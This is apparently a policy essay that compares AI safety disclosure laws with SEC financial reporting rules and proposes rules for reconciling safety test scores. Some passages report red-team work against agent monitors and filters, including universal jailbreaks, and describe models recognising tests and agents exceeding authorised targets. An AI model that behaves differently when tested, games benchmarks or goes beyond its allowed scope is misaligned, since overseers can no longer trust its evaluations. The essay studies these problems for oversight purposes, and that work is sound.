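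Missing settings do not prove selective reporting, in which a developer gets several results and publishes the most flattering. If a model's true score is 60% and repeated runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will average about 62.3%, and the best of ten about 63.1%. Trying different harnesses could raise the score far more, as the results for Astra show. Reuel and Hardy call this kind of repeated testing "benchmaxxing", but the changes to OpenAI's announcement do not establish that it happened there, since corrections and last-minute reruns would look the same from outside.

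In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 model from an internal version that differed from the one it released. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results, according to TNW. His statement is the closest thing to an admission, and it carries weight because he had worked there, but it concerns a single release and results for general performance, not safety.

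## What AI disclosure laws require, and who checks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information, and the EU requires them to report to a regulator. These laws mostly require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and none specifies a test that every developer must run.

### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve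 a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a violent or property crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

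The act does not list what a summary must contain. A developer that wrote "we tested the model's hacking ability and it stayed below our threshold" would arguably comply without stating the number of attempts, the harness or who graded the answers.

The legislature's findings called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act made reporting mandatory, but it standardized only the headings and left the measurements to the developers. This approach is defensible because a duty to explain one's thresholds does not go out of date. If a statute had instead named CORE-Bench in 2024, developers would have been reporting a nearly useless score fifteen months later.

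New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. However, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail", a phrase missing from the California act. If New York enforces this requirement, it could matter more than most of the other differences.

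Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor start in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must also publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would make it easier to collect results from many developers, but it would not supply the settings that developers leave out, which was the main gap Reuel and colleagues found.

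All three states require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They do not require a list of the changes, so the vague announcements that Zhu found could continue. A developer can also change a test without changing its framework. If the framework requires only "regular testing of hacking ability", the developer could switch from ten attempts per task to one without having to announce it. Under the SEC's rules, a company that changed how it calculated adjusted profit would have to disclose and explain the change.

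### The European approach

Under the EU AI Act, developers give their fullest report to a regulator. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This could one day mean a common test, but the article does not name one. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, they send a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and publish a summary when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

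The Code requires the developer to describe how it uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes this requirement and objects that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use the developer must give.

The table sets these laws beside the SEC's rules for non-GAAP measures. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

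| Question | SEC | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the metric? | Company | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Must the method be stated? | Yes | Only in summary | Only in summary | Only in summary, machine-readable | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Is a common metric required? | Yes, GAAP | No | No | No | No single test |
| Must changes be disclosed? | Yes, if material | Framework only | Framework only | Framework only | Framework, to the AI Office |
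| Is a misleading statement punishable? | Yes | Yes, up to $1 million | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, in answers to the AI Office |
| Who may ask questions? | SEC staff | No procedure in the act | State office, through a named contact | Auditor; state agency, through a named contact | AI Office |
| Are the answers public? | Yes, after the review | No procedure | No rule yet | Redacted audit report | No |

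### When a safety claim is misleading

The state laws most resemble Regulation G in banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Even an accurate number could breach this ban. For example, a developer might report that its model gave useful help with 1% of weapons requests when its filters were on, but also sell some customers access without the filters. The 1% figure would then mislead readers about the risk from those customers.

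The ban does not cover most of the figures in a system card. The hallucination rate that OpenAI changed and then changed back has no obvious connection to an incident that kills 50 people, so publishing a false rate would probably not breach these laws. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so a careless developer could still be liable. DXC's merger figures might have met the good-faith condition, since the SEC did not allege intent, but DXC would have struggled to show that they were reasonable because it had no policy for classifying its costs.

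The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, although the ban also covers smaller frontier developers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million.

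California does not appear to have penalised anyone publicly in the law's first eleven months, so nobody knows how a court would apply the word "misleading" to a test score.

### Who can look behind a system card

The SEC has to review every listed company's filings regularly, but neither California nor New York requires an official to read a system card. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Attorney General can investigate if someone suspects a violation.

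Employees may be the most likely source of that suspicion. At DXC, an assistant controller questioned the merger costs for several quarters before outsiders knew of the problem. California prohibits a developer from punishing employees who report a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. That would include many safety testers but perhaps not the person who writes the launch announcement. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

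New York comes closer to having a regulator. Its act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office in shares set by the department, and each must name a contact for official inquiries. The act sets no deadline for answering an inquiry and no penalty for a poor answer. But the office can make rules, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. That power is probably the best existing basis in the United States for a regular review of system cards.

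Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to supply documents or other information needed to assess compliance. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. When it requests information, the AI Office must state its purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It sent its first binding requests in late August 2026. These requests resemble SEC comment letters, except that the answers are confidential, so other developers cannot learn from them what the regulator expects and outsiders cannot judge whether it asked good questions.

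### Auditors and invited guests

From 2028, Illinois will rely on private auditors to check developers' compliance. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire one every year to report on its compliance with the act's provisions on frameworks and on its internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary of the report and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

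The Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted material, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises without taking notes.

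DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and decides which of the auditor's findings the state may read. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but an official who doubts the justification cannot simply check it against the original.

The Senate version also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. AI audits have no comparable rules yet, so for the first few years auditors will largely decide for themselves what a good audit is.

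An early draft of AB 1405, a bill in the California Legislature, would register auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. From January 2027, an auditor would have to enroll with a state agency before its first covered audit. The agency would publish information about enrolled auditors and keep any reports about them for as long as they stayed enrolled, plus ten years. The register could help a developer avoid a bad auditor, or help a journalist find out that a developer had chosen one.

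Developers have also consented to outside checks that no statute required, and these checks can be thorough. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given government testers in Britain and the United States access to unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

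In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators in-house. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company can see runs that a system card leaves out, but the company can end their access or limit what they publish.

Later that month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that said it was complying and then ignored the accord might still face a claim that it misled the public, and a listed company might face one from its investors.

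### What an auditor would need to see

A compliance audit can miss a misleading number. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each model helps with biological weapons and to have a senior manager review the results before release. The auditor finds the test, the results and the manager's signature, and reports full compliance. The published rate of harmful answers may still come from a weak test harness and a single attempt at each question, because the developer never committed to more rigorous testing.

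*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit that would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether the company follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Auditors would define their own metrics where necessary instead of only confirming the company's. They would need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff. The paper suggests protecting secrets by, for example, letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

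The paper defines four levels of audit, based on how much the auditors take on trust. At the first, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

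For a metric like the rate of harmful answers, even the second level would be a large improvement. The auditor could ask for the log of every run, including unpublished ones, count how many times the company had repeated the test, and regrade a sample of the answers by hand. SEC investigators did something similar with DXC's spreadsheets.

The timing of audits is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a developer that releases a new model every three months could publish a clean report largely about models that few customers still use.

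Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if developers had to buy more audits. The proposal still deserves consideration, especially as the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill that would license and oversee independent verifiers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study the idea.

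### Congress and the state laws

Federal law could override much of this. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some of them as pre-empted. Neither step is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president and the commission cannot pre-empt state law themselves (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

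On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Under the bill, no state could add "new substantive obligations" to the rules on how AI developers disclose risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits. A New York regulation requiring developers to answer questions about their system cards might well count as such an obligation, even though the RAISE Act itself is older than the bill.

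On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change may reflect the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also took full control of six more states, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that states may move faster than Congress.

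*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would pre-empt state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Fiefia is right about the pace, and the states have so far done most of the work of regulating AI. But Schruers has the better argument on metrics. A common measure is useful because everyone reports the same one. If three states each required a different hacking test, a developer could still draw attention to whichever result it liked best.

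A federal minimum would not settle this, because if Congress named one test and New York another, it would be hard to tell whether New York's was "more protective" or merely different.

### A comment-letter process for system cards

A regulator could do a good deal without a common metric by reading system cards and questioning developers about them, as SEC staff question companies about earnings releases. No detailed proposal for such a process appears to exist. Drafting a sample letter is the clearest way to see how it might work.

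The letter could concern OpenAI's claim that Astra, unlike Sol, never went beyond its authorised target. A reviewer might ask OpenAI how many trials it ran on each model, whether Astra's safeguards were on, what counted as going beyond the target, and whether it ran any version of the test that it did not report. Anyone who follows the subject could write these questions, but OpenAI does not have to answer an outsider. Under SB 53, it does not have to answer California either, unless the Attorney General opens an investigation.

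The first requirement is therefore a legal duty to reply, with a penalty for false answers. The AI Office already has this. New York's office might be able to create it by regulation, but a developer could argue that a power to add "reporting or publication requirements" does not cover individual questions, so amending the act would be safer. The SEC also has leverage that no AI regulator in the United States has, because a company like Groupon cannot sell shares to the public until its registration takes effect. State reviewers would be writing about models that customers were already using, and would have to rely on the threat of a penalty or embarrassment.

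The process would need few staff, but they would be hard to find. Suppose ten developers each release five significant models a year, and a review takes two specialists four weeks. That makes 400 person-weeks of work, or about nine full-time reviewers. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3.6 million a year, or $360,000 per developer. New York can already recover such costs from developers. The reviewers would have to know how a harness or a grader changes a score, and most people with this knowledge work for developers or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for auditors who move to or from developers. The same rule would suit reviewers, though it would make hiring harder.

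Deadlines would have to be much shorter than the SEC's. METR tested Sol in June 2026 and OpenAI announced Astra in September, so a reviewer with a backlog like the SEC's recent five-month one could end up publishing questions about a model after its replacement had gone on sale. A reviewer might send the first letter within 30 days of a release and allow ten working days for an answer. That pace is reasonable for companies that must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

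Publishing a letter to one company lets the others use it as guidance, but publication should sometimes wait. If a question reveals a way around a filter, the developer needs time to fix the filter first. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay for sensitive facts about which models a developer uses internally, with regulators learning first and the public later. Most answers would need little delay. The number of trials and the state of the safeguards would not help an attacker, so an office could publish them 20 business days after the review closes, as the SEC can.

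A small part of the correspondence should probably never be published. A list of the laboratory steps on which a model gave expert help would be valuable to someone trying to make a weapon. The regulator could read the list at the developer's offices and publish only the number of steps tested, the scoring method and the result. The regulator should also decide for itself what to withhold. Under the state laws the developer makes the first decision, and it may withhold a result as dangerous when the result is only embarrassing.

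New York would also have to keep what it received confidential. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law, but it does not mention answers to questions about a system card. Without a clear exemption, developers would have good reason to tell the office as little as possible.

Even a well-run review process could make system cards less informative. The SEC's campaign against full non-GAAP income statements removed detail that analysts had been using. AI developers could cut even more, because the state laws require only summaries and most of what a long system card contains is voluntary. If reviewers question only what is in the document, developers that publish more tests will face more questions, which gives them a reason to publish less. To counter this, reviewers would have to question the shortest system cards most extensively,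 asking which tests the developer ran, which it left out and why.

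## A reconciliation rule for AI safety metrics

A rule modelled on Regulation G would require a developer to show a standard score beside its own and itemise the differences. The developer would have to rerun the test before publishing, because telling a regulator how many attempts it allowed does not show what the score would have been with more. Nobody appears to have drafted such a rule in detail, and the main difficulty is that differences in test scores do not add up the way dollar adjustments do.

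Suppose a developer tests whether its model can complete hazardous tasks with safeguards on, one attempt per task and no tools, and reports a success rate of 4%. The organisation that designed the test has a standard protocol with safeguards off, ten attempts per task and tools such as web search. Under that protocol, the same model succeeds on 38% of the tasks. Both figures are defensible. The 4% is roughly how often an ordinary customer would succeed with a single request, and the 38% is closer to how often a determined attacker could succeed with a stolen copy of the model.

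### Four policies

| Policy | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Leave the choice to developers | 4% |
| Allow only standardized metrics | 38% |
| Require the method, but no common metric (the SEC's 2020 guidance) | 4%, with safeguards on, one attempt and no tools |
| Require both figures and a reconciliation (Regulation G) | 38% and 4%, with the steps between them |

There is a good case for letting developers choose the test. They know where their own defences are weak, and they can build a new test in weeks, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator that picks the wrong test may do harm, because every developer will work to improve that number and neglect risks it does not cover. But if developers choose, the one with the weakest test will look the safest, and a reader who sees only the 4% cannot tell that the test was weak.

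Allowing only the standardized figure would protect people who read only the headline. They could compare developers directly, and no developer would gain by searching for flattering settings. The SEC staff took a similar view of Groupon's adjusted profit, which they rejected despite its full reconciliation. But a developer that had spent heavily on safeguards could not publish the 4%, which is the evidence that they work, so it would have less reason to spend the money.

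A requirement to disclose the method could start now, for any test, without a standard-setter. It has some official support from Canada's industry department (ISED), whose *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. With the method disclosed, a reader would know that the 4% came from a single attempt without tools and could guess that it was low, but could not tell whether the standard figure was 8% or 38%.

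*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a similar case involving OpenAI's o3 model. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology. The test's designer, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

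OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report, and the early version also had slightly different questions. But the case shows that an accurate description of the method can leave readers with the wrong conclusion. Readers given both sets of figures would have seen the improvement.

That is the best argument for requiring both figures. The developer can still publish the number it prefers and explain why, and readers learn how much its choices affect the result. The developer also has less to gain from a weak test if it knows readers will see the gap between the two figures. However, requiring both is the most expensive of the four policies, and it works only where a standard protocol exists.

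### Why the steps depend on their order

To reconcile 4% to 38%, the developer changes one setting at a time and runs the test again after each change.

| Order of changes | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, attempts, tools | +11 (to 15%) | +12 (to 27%) | +11 (to 38%) | 34 |
| Tools, attempts, safeguards | +2 (to 6%) | +8 (to 14%) | +24 (to 38%) | 34 |

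Both rows are correct, but the safeguards account for 11 points in the first and 24 in the second. With the safeguards on, filters block most of what the model could do with tools, so adding tools adds only 2 points. With the safeguards off and ten attempts allowed, tools add 11. A developer advertising its safeguards would choose the second row, and a critic who thought them weak would choose the first. A company's restructuring cost doesn't have this ambiguity because it is $12 million wherever it appears in the table.

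There are three ways to deal with this. A regulator could prescribe one order for everyone, which would stop developers from choosing the most flattering one and make their tables comparable. This would also require fairly little testing, since each table needs only four results. But the order would be arbitrary, and it would determine which setting looked most important.

Another remedy is to average over all possible orders. Economists have the same problem when they divide a change in inequality among its causes. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based this kind of average on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*.

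The average requires results for all eight combinations of the three settings, and the two orders above supply six of them. Suppose the other two are 9% (safeguards on, ten attempts, no tools) and 20% (safeguards off, one attempt, tools).

| | One attempt, no tools | One attempt, tools | Ten attempts, no tools | Ten attempts, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 4% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Safeguards off | 15% | 20% | 27% | 38% |

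Three settings can change in six different orders. Across those orders, turning off the safeguards adds 11, 11, 14, 18, 24 and 24 points, an average of 17. The same calculation gives 11 points for the extra attempts and 6 for tools. The three averages add up to 34 points, and using them avoids having to choose one order.

The averages divide the gap fairly, but a reader cannot use them to undo a step, which is the main use of a reconciliation in finance. Suppose she accepts that the safeguards should stay on but thinks a real attacker would have tools and try ten times. Subtracting the average for safeguards from the standard figure gives 38 − 17 = 21%, while subtracting the value in the first row of the earlier table gives 38 − 11 = 27%. The true answer is 14%, and she can find it only by looking it up among the eight results.

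Publishing all eight combinations is therefore the best remedy when only a few settings differ. A developer needs all eight results to calculate the averages, so publishing them requires no further testing. Readers can then choose the result that matches the attacker they have in mind, such as the 14% for persistent misuse of the public product or the 38% for theft.

The one-attempt figures need no extra runs, because the developer can take them from the first of the ten attempts at each task. Running ten attempts at each of 100 tasks with each of the four pairings of safeguards and tools takes 4,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for the standard protocol alone and 2,100 for a fixed order that starts with the safeguards. At $20 a run for computing and grading, the full table would cost $80,000, though a test in which an agent works for days could cost far more. The number of combinations doubles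 with every extra setting, so a rule should cover the two or three settings that matter most and require developers to follow the standard protocol on the rest.

Sampling error is harder to avoid. With 100 tasks, the step from 4% to 6% is a difference of two tasks, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 6 points if the two runs are independent. With 1,000 tasks it is still almost 2 points. Using the same tasks in both settings reduces the error somewhat, but many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer than 1,000 tasks. Reed and colleagues mention a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which a single answer was worth 3 points. A small test may show that 4% and 38% are different but be too imprecise to confirm any of the steps between them. Developers should publish the margins with the table, and readers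 should ignore steps smaller than the margin.

### What STREAM already supplies

Developers could use an existing format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a 28-criterion standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer should state, among other things, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it prompted the model, what tools and computing limits applied, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is. It should also acknowledge and justify any departure from the test designer's recommended method.

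One criterion comes close to a reconciliation because it calls for results under other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented model that scores 47.3% under the developer's usual method. More scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through a task, raises the score to 52.6%, which the sample table labels "+5.3pp vs baseline". The last row gives 63.7%, with a longer time limit and the best of five answers. Because both settings change at once, a reader cannot tell how much each contributed to the extra 11.1 points.

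The sample table also starts from the developer's own method and doesn't reconcile it to one set by someone else. A developer can fully satisfy the criterion without running any alternative tests, as long as it explains why it ran none. STREAM therefore provides most of the form of a reconciliation, but it neither sets a reference measure nor requires developers to run one. Its criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score full marks with a poor test.

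Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reports fell short of the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, and the other seven by none. No report gave full details of how its developer had elicited the model's abilities, and a reconciliation would need those settings. The reports came out before STREAM did, and all three graders had helped to write it. They believe that reporting has become more detailed over time.

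McCaslin and colleagues also note that in two tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that training the model never to refuse may have damaged its abilities. The "safeguards off" result can therefore come from a slightly different and weaker model, in which case the standard figure understates the danger.

### Draft rules

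Adapted from the SEC's rules, a set for AI safety metrics might read:

1. A developer that publishes its own result on a test with a standard protocol must also publish the result under that protocol, and the results for each combination of the main settings that differ.
2. The standard result must come first and be at least as prominent, in the launch announcement as well as the system card.
3. Only a result under the standard protocol may carry the name of the test alone. Any other result must carry its settings too.
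4. A developer must keep its method from one model to the next, or recalculate the earlier figure by the new method.
5. A developer that leaves out some runs must apply the same reason to runs that went well and runs that went badly, and must state how many it left out.
6. No figure may mislead, even if it complies with the other rules.

The second rule goes further than Regulation G because most people learn about a new model from the launch announcement or from news stories based on it. Prominence therefore matters most in the announcement, which a rule limited to system cards would not cover.

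Labels need a rule because the name of a test can cover several different measurements. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They traced the claim to its source and found that the score was for a version called MATH-500. The third rule would bar the invented developer from writing "4% on the hazardous-task test" but allow "4% with safeguards, one attempt and no tools", which still fits in a headline.

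To illustrate the fourth rule, suppose last year's model succeeded on 10% of tasks. This year the developer adopts a stricter definition of success and reports 7% for the new model. This looks like an improvement, but the old model scores 6% under the new definition, so the new model is more dangerous. If only the definition or the grader has changed, the developer can regrade the old model's stored answers. If the tasks or tools have changed, it has to run the old model again, so it needs to keep a working copy.

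The fifth rule covers selection that can happen without intent to deceive. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer is most likely to examine the runs in which the model succeeds, because those are the bad results. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs. The developer checks the 20 successes and removes eight in which the model exploited a bug, which leaves 12 successes in 92 runs, or 13%. If it had checked the failures as carefully, it would have found 25 in which the test software crashed before the model could finish. Removing those too would make the rate 12 in 67, or 18%. METR's three time horizons for Sol show that such decisions can matter more than anything else in a test.

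### Choosing a reference test, and replacing it

A reconciliation rule can work even though AI has no agreed reference measure, because each test can have its own standard protocol, usually the one its designer recommends. ARC Prize already runs its puzzle games this way. The protocol does not have to be the best possible measure, as long as someone other than the AI developer fixed it in advance.

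The designer must be independent of the developers. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath would have put its designer's independence in doubt. SecureBio is one organisation that could do this work. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and has published its own reports on models it assessed before release. A regulator would still have to decide which tests should have a standard protocol, and it could sensibly begin with two or three in biology and hacking.

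O'Reilly's warning against setting standards too early is harder to answer. If a regulator had adopted the single-answer virology test in early 2025, the official figures would have shown no difference between o1 and o3. A reconciliation rule would have limited the damage, because a developer or outside tester could also have published results from the harder version. But the prominence rule would have put the less informative number first. The regulator would therefore need the power to suspend a standard quickly, and each standard should expire after perhaps 18 months unless the regulator renews it.

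Expiry would also help with tests that models have mastered, such as CORE-Bench. When a new test replaces an old one, developers should run both once on the same model. Suppose that model scores 95% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and its successor scores 55% on the new one. Readers can then see progress that the old test could barely measure, although they cannot convert old scores into new ones.

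Leaked questions cause the opposite error, since a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is. The usual precaution is to keep the questions private and replace some regularly. Developers could still publish one sample question, which Reed and colleagues consider much less risky than publishing the whole test.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An AI model might do something similar without anyone planning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test session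 and one real session at random, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1%, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

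This is a serious problem for AI testing, but it affects the developer's figure as much as the standard one, so it is no reason to publish only the developer's. It could also distort the steps between the two figures, because ten attempts at a weapons question with all safeguards off may look much more like a test than a single customer request. EvalDetectBench also measures how easily models recognise each test, so a regulator could choose tests that are harder to recognise and publish the recognition score alongside the result. The rules should also let a developer or evaluator report that it has no reliable figure and explain why, since publishing a number that the tester does not believe would be worse.

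Developers may also train their models specifically to do well on the standard test. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tried several versions of a model to find one that fits a particular benchmark, though in tests of general ability rather than safety. A developer could train its model to refuse the standard questions while still answering similar ones. The reconciliation would not reveal this, because both the 4% and the 38% would be too low. Keeping the questions private makes such training harder. Reviewers can also partly check for it by looking at the developer's other tests. If the standard score falls sharply while scores on similar tests stay the same, they have good reason to ask why.

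### Dangerous detail

A table of success rates could help an attacker even though it contains no instructions. The invented table shows that someone with tools who tries ten times will succeed more than twice as often as someone who tries once, even with the safeguards on. An attacker may well have guessed that already. A result showing that a particular way of phrasing requests defeats the filters would help an attacker more.

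An *Issue Brief* on tests of biological risk from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts information into three tiers. Developers would publish the study's limitations and results on public benchmarks, share detailed methods within trusted networks, and disclose specific weaknesses only in private. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of training go only to governments, while test results also go to independent experts and to other developers that share their own.

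Under STREAM, a developer may leave out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. For a reconciliation, the institute could confirm that the developer followed the standard protocol and that the unpublished steps lead to the published totals. Readers would have to trust the institute, but they would no longer rely on the developer alone.

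### Where only definitions and consistency can apply

Many safety metrics have no common unit, and no reply fully answers this objection to a reconciliation rule. Nobody can subtract a time horizon of 11 hours from a success rate of 38%, and no sequence of changes turns a hacking test into a virology test. What a rule can require therefore depends on how similar the two metrics being reconciled are.

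| What differs between the figures | What a rule could require |
|---|---|
| Settings on the same test | Both figures, and the combinations between them |
| Grader or scoring of the same answers | Both figures, from regrading stored answers |
| Old and new editions of a test | One model's results on both editions |
| The whole test | Definition, clear label, consistent method |
| A risk level defined in words | Definition, and an explanation of any change |

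Human expert scores can sometimes give different tests a rough common scale. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model did better than the experts on three tests and about as well on the other three. This comparison is more informative than six unrelated percentages, but it is not a reconciliation, and it can mislead. On the virology test, the experts took a harder version with several correct answers per question, while Gemini took the easier version, so the comparison favoured the model.

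The SEC's 2020 guidance on company metrics is the better precedent for tests that only the developer runs. OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target has no outside protocol to which its results could be reconciled. A rule could still require OpenAI to define the measure and to test Sol and Astra under the same conditions before comparing them.
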